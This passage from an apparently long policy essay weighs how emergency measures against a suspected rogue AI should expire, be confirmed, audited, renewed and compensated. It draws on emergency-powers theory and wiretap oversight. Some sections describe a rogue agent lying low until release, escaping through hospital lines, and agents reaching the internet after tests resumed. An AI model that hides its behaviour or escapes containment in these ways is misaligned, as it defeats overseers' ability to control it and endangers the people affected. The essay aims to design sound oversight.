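If the confirmer has no answer by hour 12 and the measure lapses, the AI is released just as if it had been cleared. If the probability that the AI is rogue is still 10%, another 12 hours would cost an expected $21.6 million, while releasing it would risk an expected $100 million. One extension is therefore worthwhile if an answer is likely within that time, but an unlimited right to extend would bring back the 18-day shutdown.

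The default could depend on who caused the delay:

- If the responder withheld evidence, the measure ends.
- If a developer or customer has the records but refuses to show them, the confirmer can extend the measure until it does, up to a fixed limit.
- If nobody has the records, or the confirmer is simply overloaded, the measure continues once for 12 hours and then shrinks to the machines that a record directly links to the attack.

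The responder who withholds evidence may be a government. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes the foreign secretary's refusal in 2023 to give the commissioner certain documents, which the commissioner got in September 2024 after challenging the refusal. A confirmer with a 12-hour deadline could not win such an argument in time, but wouldn't need to if the measure ended automatically when evidence was withheld.

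### Who may not confirm

The rule should bar the developer, whoever ordered the measure, their subordinates, the developer's competitors and anyone whose pay depends on the decision from confirming the measure. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill, the secretary who ordered a shutdown would also decide any petition to reconsider it, though the company could also go to court. The bill would require the company to notify affected users where practicable, but it gives them no confirmer to send evidence to. Congress could fix much of this by making each order expire after a fixed number of hours unless a judge or an independent technical body upheld it.

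Responders should not be able to search for a confirmer who will agree. In the US, a request to extend foreign-intelligence surveillance of an American now generally goes to the judge who approved the surveillance, and applicants for a wiretap must disclose earlier applications involving the same people or places. A containment rule could assign one confirmer to each case and require responders to report any previous refusal.

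For the broadest measures, the confirmer may need political authority as well as technical skill. During the debate on the Civil Contingencies Act, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 26* (2004), the Conservative MP Patrick Mercer proposed that a small cross-party committee check emergency regulations before the full Parliament did. The final Act has no such committee. A similar group could approve by telephone a request to renew a network shutdown, after technical confirmers had told it what the records showed.

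### Routine approval

A confirmer may begin to approve everything, especially when too many cases arrive. IPCO reports that public authorities were marking more and more of their requests for communications data as Priority 2, a grade meant only for urgent needs, which put pressure on its staff. Requests for such data rose 31.5% between 2020 and 2024, and the government then cut IPCO's budget by about 4%. People who confirm containment measures could face the same problem if providers call every suspension urgent.

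A refusal rate near zero would be more worrying for provisional measures than it is for wiretaps. Officers need the same grounds to start an emergency wiretap as a judge needs to approve it, so a careful officer should rarely be refused. But an engineer who acts on a 3% suspicion that a system is rogue will usually be wrong, so a good confirmer should release most of the systems. If confirmers uphold nearly every measure, either engineers are waiting for much stronger evidence than the rule requires, or the confirmers aren't checking properly.

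An auditor can test whether confirmers are checking the evidence by reopening a random sample of upheld cases once the developer's records are available. The auditor can also occasionally add an invented case to the queue, such as a suspension based on two copies of the same log. A confirmer who upholds that suspension has not checked where the evidence came from.

### Repeated renewal

American wiretap orders last at most 30 days but can be extended. The longest federal wiretap that ended in 2025 had run for 330 days on ten extensions, according to the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Courts authorised 1,735 wiretaps and 1,242 extensions. Long investigations may justify many of the extensions, but a short limit on each order doesn't prevent a measure from lasting many months.

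Issuing a new order can have the same effect as extending an old one. British emergency regulations last for at most 30 days, but ministers can make new ones. An amendment in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2004) would have ended any series of regulations after 90 days, but the final Act has no such cap. Under a similar rule reproduced by Better Regulation, certain urgent orders by the British Treasury lapse after 28 days without Parliament's approval, but the Treasury can issue new ones.

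Reviewers should add up the total time each customer spends under any measure, and check how many renewals rely on the same records as the previous measure. A rule could forbid a new measure against the same system unless the responder has new evidence, and cap the total time at, say, 72 hours unless a court allows more.

### An AI that stays quiet until release

A frozen machine does nothing whether or not its AI is rogue, so inactivity during the measure is not evidence of innocence. If the agent is still running with limited access, it might behave well until the measure expires, particularly if it can find out when that is. The sign that a rogue AI was wrongly released is that the attack resumes soon afterward.

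An attack can resume soon after a suspension ends, even if the AI was not deliberately waiting for that. In July, OpenAI's agents reached the internet again within about a day of OpenAI resuming its tests. A provider should therefore release one machine first, with limited network access and close monitoring, before restoring the rest. If the attack resumes, one new record of it should be enough to suspend the machines again.

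This won't catch an agent that waits for weeks. Running a copy of the weights in a sealed environment can help, because investigators can see what the agent does when it appears to be free. That test can continue after the customer's other services are back online.

### Restart costs that outlast the measure

Expiry saves much less if systems stay down after the provider restores access, as Railway's did in May. If customers in the worked example needed three more days to recover after a 12-hour measure, at the same hourly cost, C would rise from $24 million to $168 million and the threshold from 2.3% to 14%.

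To detect this failure, reviewers have to measure the time until normal service returns, not just the time until release, and someone has to report the damage. Australian agencies must tell the country's ombudsman within seven days if a data disruption warrant has caused material loss or damage to people lawfully using a computer. Providers could have the same duty after a provisional measure and could use the reports to set more realistic thresholds for the next incident.

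### Which measures should end by default

The alternative to expiry is to keep a measure until someone verifies that the AI is safe or the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher's escalatory measures work this way, as do the American agencies' practices for developers that stop their own agents. This avoids releasing a dangerous AI because confirmation was slow. But showing that an AI is safe is often much harder than showing that an attack happened, so a measure triggered by a false alarm could last for weeks.

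Keeping an unconfirmed measure in place makes most sense when the party it harms also holds the evidence. A developer that stops its own test can read the agent's logs, and has a reason to do so quickly because its research is on hold. A customer whose supplier has lost access to a model can't produce the developer's logs, however much money the customer is losing. When a measure mainly harms people who don't hold the evidence, whoever wants it to continue should have to justify it.

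| Measure | Suitable default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a developer's own agent | Keep until someone verifies that it is safe to restart | The developer bears the cost and holds the records |
| Freeze one suspect machine | Keep until an investigator has checked it, after giving the customer a clean copy of its data | Little service is lost, and the machine may hold evidence |
| Suspend a customer's whole estate | End after about 12 hours | The customer's losses grow every hour |
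| Withdraw a model from all users | End after 24 to 72 hours | Most of those affected have no access to the evidence |
| Cut a route or a region's traffic | End within a few hours | Many people lose service, and most have no connection to the AI |
| Shut down power | Confirm before acting | People may die before the measure expires |

Setting a power cut to expire can't make it safe to order on weak evidence, because expiry reduces the harm of a false alarm only when that harm grows with time. If most of the harm comes in the first hour, a 12-hour limit barely changes how much evidence is needed.

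Responders can also combine the two defaults. At hour 12, the engineer's customer could regain its website, payment system and backups, while the machine that attacked other networks stays frozen until an investigator examines it.

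## Whether acting early under such rules is legitimate

An expiry time limits how long a mistake lasts, but it doesn't justify the mistake to the people who lose service. Suppose a minister orders carriers to disconnect a region for six hours. Hospital logs and a carrier's records show an attack coming from machines there, responders can't isolate the machines, and officials put the chance of a rogue AI at 30%. A pharmacist in the region can't open prescriptions and has to turn patients away. Her loss is certain, the suspicion is probably wrong, and she got no hearing first because a hearing would have taken longer than the disconnection. The order is legitimate only if she could reasonably accept it as a fair use of power even after learning that the suspicion was wrong.

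### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lose

The best argument to offer the pharmacist is that she would have agreed to the rule before knowing whom it would affect. Suppose false alarms under the rule disconnect each resident for six hours once every 20 years, but the rule prevents a two-week outage that would otherwise happen once a century. On average, each resident would lose 18 minutes of service a year to false alarms and avoid losing more than three hours to the longer outage. Someone who didn't know which outage they would suffer would have good reason to accept the rule.

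The pharmacist never signed anything, so this is not real consent. A public vote in the legislature is closer to consent than a minister's decision on the night, and arguably closer than a cloud contract that customers can only accept or refuse.

Advance rules also limit what the minister can do to the pharmacist. If the rule names the records that must exist before a region is disconnected, the minister can't disconnect one because its voters support another party, and the pharmacist can check afterwards whether the records existed. The minister has to state reasons at the time, so nobody can invent better ones later. The order ends unless the government makes its case, so the pharmacist doesn't have to prove anything about machines she has never seen.

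Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, argues that rules constraining the executive help it respond effectively to terrorism, though following them slavishly can hinder the response. Rules can also allow for haste, which helps answer the objection some officials will raise that rules get in the way during an emergency. Hospital staff, for example, normally match a patient's blood before a transfusion, but if the patient is bleeding to death they may give group O blood without waiting for the match. Because that exception was worked out in advance, the staff don't have to improvise.

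### One disconnection order, three verdicts

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American law professors developed competing accounts of how much power a government should have in an emergency. They wrote mostly about terrorism and detention, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to the minister's disconnection order.

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) proposes letting a government act alone for one week, or at most two if the legislature isn't sitting. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. Further extensions of two months would need 60% of the votes, then 70%, then 80%. Opposition parties would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, which would have immediate access to all the government's documents. Ackerman expects a government to use its powers more cautiously from the start if it will soon need its opponents'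 votes.

Ackerman's approach would allow the minister's order if a law provided for it and the minister recorded the grounds at once. The time limits would have to be far shorter, since a week offline would ruin many businesses. The rising majorities are harder to adapt. They work for Ackerman because support for the emergency should fade as public panic does, but a rogue AI may be just as dangerous on the third day as on the first.

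Suppose five confirmers vote on whether to renew the disconnection, and each independently recognises a real rogue AI 90% of the time. If renewal requires three votes, the group would release a real rogue AI in about 1% of cases. A four-vote rule would raise this to 8%, and a five-vote rule to 41%. Requiring ever larger majorities is therefore a poor way to settle whether the suspicion is true. It is better suited to deciding whether the public should keep bearing the loss, which is a question for elected representatives.

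Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, distrusts emergency laws because powers created for a crisis tend to spread into ordinary law. He would keep the ordinary rules strict and accept that officials will sometimes have to break them. Officials would have to act openly and for the public good, then let the public approve or reject what they did. Approval could come through a law protecting them from lawsuits, re-election, a pardon or a jury's refusal to convict. Gross also holds that the best available action can still wrong someone, so whoever disconnects the pharmacist might be making the right choice and still have to answer for the wrong it does.

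Gross gives the example of Captain Little, an American naval officer who seized a Danish ship on presidential instructions that went further than the law allowed. The Supreme Court held Little liable for damages in 1804, and Congress later covered his costs. Gross points out that this did not make the seizure legal. The arrangement compensated the people Little had wronged without ruining an officer who had followed orders.

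A minister with no legal power to disconnect the region could likewise break the law, admit it publicly and ask the legislature for approval. But the minister would need the carriers' staff to break the law too, and many of them would reasonably call a lawyer first. Gross wants officials to be unsure of approval so that they don't break the law lightly, but in an incident lasting hours this uncertainty would also deter people who ought to act. His approach makes most sense for attacks that the rule-makers didn't foresee.

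In *Accommodating Emergencies*, Posner and Vermeule (2003) argue that courts should defer more to the executive during an emergency so that it can act quickly and decisively. They accept that the government will then violate some rights, but say that higher stakes can make this tolerable. A court that followed this view would probably uphold the minister's order and might also uphold a long extension.

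Critics of deference say that emergencies work like a ratchet because the executive keeps some of its extra power after each one. Posner and Vermeule reply that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets such power rise but not fall, and that changes in technology and population better explain the executive's growth. AI containment may provide such a mechanism. Once carriers have built and tested a way to disconnect a region within minutes, the next order is much easier to give, and nobody has much reason to dismantle the equipment.

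The case for deference is strongest in the first six hours, when a court could hardly hear both sides. It is weaker here than in a war, because companies rather than the government hold most of the records, and a judge could read the relevant extracts the next day. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that courts should review the facts behind the claim of an emergency, and should stop deferring when there is reason to believe that officials are lying about the emergency or grossly exaggerating it. For the minister's order, those facts would include whether the hospital logs exist and show what the minister said.

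The table extends each account to the minister's order.

| Question | Ackerman | Gross | Posner and Vermeule |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the minister disconnect the region at once? | Yes, under an existing law and with the grounds on record | Yes if necessary, but openly and at personal risk if no law allows it | Yes, and courts should rarely interfere |
| May the order last 18 days? | Only if the legislature votes for it | Only if the minister is prepared to seek public approval for all of it | Probably, while the government has a rational basis for it |
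| What does the pharmacist get if the suspicion was wrong? | Payment from the government | Possibly damages, even if the public approves the order | Nothing from deference itself |

Ackerman's account gives the pharmacist the most reason to accept the order, because it provides for her losses as well as the minister's need to act. Posner and Vermeule could answer that she also benefits from a government that can stop real attacks quickly. She does, but a law passed beforehand can let the minister act just as quickly without requiring her to trust the minister's judgement for 18 days.

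### Triggers written by people with backup lines

The people who write the triggers may never suffer an outage. A ministry may have satellite links, and a large company can move its work to another region, while the pharmacist has one broadband line. The risk also varies by place. If a town beside a cluster of data centres had false alarms 12 times as often as the average in the earlier example, each resident would lose about 3.6 hours a year, slightly more than the rule saves them, so they would have no reason to agree to it.

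Ackerman worries about a similar unfairness, since each wave of terrorism makes a different part of the population look suspicious. With AI, suspicion might fall on foreign customers or on small firms that run open-weight models. To reduce the problem, legislators could give such groups a say in drafting the triggers, publish figures on who loses service, and refuse to exempt ordinary government offices. These measures would not make the burden equal, so the town beside the data centres would still have a claim to compensation.

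### Evidence that the pharmacist cannot see

A suspect can't respond to evidence they haven't seen. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained on secret evidence must at least be told enough about the allegations to answer them effectively. Britain uses security-cleared special advocates, lawyers who can read the secret material and challenge it on the suspect's behalf. They generally can't discuss it with the suspect after reading it, so they may not learn of an innocent explanation.

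Some secrecy is reasonable in the first hours, but it should end quickly. Ackerman notes that details of where investigators are searching lose much of their value within a week, and the addresses of machines that are already offline are unlikely to stay sensitive even that long. A rule could let the minister rely on secret evidence for the first order but forbid renewing the order on secret evidence alone. The pharmacist could do little with the evidence once it was disclosed, but the owner of the suspected machines could use it to challenge the order, and a successful challenge would restore the pharmacist's service too.

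### A confirmer with ties to one side

If the minister chooses who confirms the evidence, the pharmacist has almost no extra reason to accept the order. The Roman Republic had a rule for a similar problem: when the Senate called for a dictator, one of the two consuls appointed him but couldn't appoint himself, so neither consul had much to gain from declaring an emergency. According to Ackerman, Rome had about 90 dictators in 300 years, and none stayed beyond the six-month limit. A minister who wants to disconnect a region should likewise have no say in who checks the evidence.

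A confirmer with ties can still provide useful evidence. If a body that depends on the state rejects the state's order, the pharmacist has good reason to believe it, because it has gone against its own interest. The same is true if a body that depends on the developer concludes that the developer's AI is out of control. A rule could therefore require one confirmer of each kind to agree before a renewal, as long as they don't rely on the same log.

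Some governments will refuse to be bound by a confirmer. They could use a weaker check like France's, where a president who wants to use emergency powers must consult the constitutional court, which publishes an opinion that the president may ignore. A public finding that the logs don't support the minister's claim would at least make the order harder to defend.

### Harm that expiry cannot undo

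If a patient dies because doctors couldn't open a scan while the hospital was disconnected, restoring the network at hour six doesn't help that patient, and no one can compensate them. But the attack may also kill patients, so refusing ever to disconnect a hospital would not protect them either.

It is better to keep hospitals and emergency calls connected during a wider disconnection, through lines that carriers have set up and tested beforehand. A rogue agent might try to escape through those lines, so they should carry traffic only between listed addresses. If a region has no such lines, the minister should confirm the suspicion before disconnecting it, as with a power cut, unless the attack is already doing comparable harm.

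### Justified decisions and correct ones

A decision is *justified* if the evidence available at the time met the threshold, and *correct* if the suspicion turns out to be true. With a threshold of 10%, most of the justified decisions will turn out to be incorrect. A responder who acts on an anonymous post and happens to catch a real rogue AI has made a correct but unjustified decision.

Later confirmation should not excuse a responder who acted without grounds. American courts apply the same reasoning to police searches, where finding drugs doesn't make a search lawful if the police had no grounds for it. Containment differs in one respect, because nobody should release a confirmed rogue AI to punish the person who caught it. The decision to continue containment should therefore depend on whether the suspicion is true, even though the responder should be judged on whether they had grounds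 to act.

Gross relies on public approval after the event, but by then voters will know how the incident ended, and they are likely to judge the decision by its outcome rather than by the evidence available at the time. They may forgive a minister who guessed right and punish one who had good evidence but was unlucky. If officials expect as much blame for a false alarm as credit for a success, they will act only when the probability that the AI is rogue is above 50%, even if the potential losses justify acting at 10%.

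Reviewers can avoid this by judging the responder's file before they learn the outcome. The file should contain only the evidence the responder had or could quickly have obtained, the measure chosen, and the reasons for it. A reviewer who would have made the same choice should find it justified, however it turned out.

Outcomes are still useful for checking many decisions together. If an engineer suspends 50 customers, each with an estimated 10% probability of being a real case, about five should turn out to be real. If the estimates were right and the cases independent, the chance of finding none would be only about 0.5%, so a reviewer who found none should conclude that the estimates were too high. Regional disconnections should be far too rare for this check to work.

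### Who deserves blame

A responder who followed the rule and turned out to be wrong deserves no blame. If the rule was bad, the people who wrote it are at fault and should have to explain how they estimated the losses. Reviewers should examine failures to act the same way they examine false alarms. If only false alarms lead to an inquiry, a responder who has all the required records may still do nothing because that is safer for them.

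Dishonesty needs a stricter response than honest error. Ackerman would have judges allow officials wide discretion when reviewing their decisions afterwards, but award punitive damages for outrageous conduct, such as when an inspector jails a neighbour out of spite. An official who had to state the grounds immediately can't easily replace them when the victim sues. Similarly, an engineer who suspended a friend's competitor would have had to cite specific records, and a reviewer could find that they didn't exist.

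Making officials pay damages themselves probably deters less than it seems to. Gross acknowledged in 2003 that the US government almost always covered such costs for its employees, and the Supreme Court has since made it much harder to sue them personally. It would also be unfair to ruin an engineer financially for an honest mistake. Dismissal, or losing the authority to order suspensions, is a more realistic penalty for acting without grounds.

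### Paying people who lost service

The pharmacist should receive compensation even if nobody did anything wrong. A government that takes land for a road pays the owner, even when the road is justified. Ackerman notes that American law does not guarantee compensation to innocent people the state imprisons by mistake, and argues that emergency detention should include that guarantee. He cites Canada's Emergencies Act, which requires compensation for people injured by emergency measures. Disconnecting the pharmacist is much less serious than detaining her, but the principle is similar because she bears a loss to make everyone else safer.

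She should receive the money even if the suspicion was correct. Her pharmacy had nothing to do with the rogue AI, and she lost the same day's trade either way. Paying only after false alarms would also give the government a financial reason to insist that the AI was rogue and to pressure the confirmer. Ackerman similarly warns that if the state owed nothing to detainees it later charged, officials might charge innocent people to avoid paying. He suggests paying all detainees promptly and recovering the money from those who turn out to be guilty. A customer whose carelessness let an agent escape could likewise have to repay what it received.

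Ackerman wants the compensation to come from the budget of the agency that acted, so that it has a reason to release innocent people quickly. He accepts that the legislature might reimburse the agency for some of it. But an agency that orders containment may act too rarely if it pays for all the damage its orders cause while others receive most of the benefit. It would be better for the agency to pay a fixed share and for a public fund, perhaps financed partly by a levy on large developers, to pay the rest.

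The size of the fund would show how much a low threshold costs. At the 2.3% threshold in the earlier example of a 12-hour measure, the government should be ready to pay about $1 billion in false-alarm compensation for each rogue AI it catches. If it considers that too expensive, it should require stronger evidence or a narrower measure instead of leaving the pharmacist to cover the cost.
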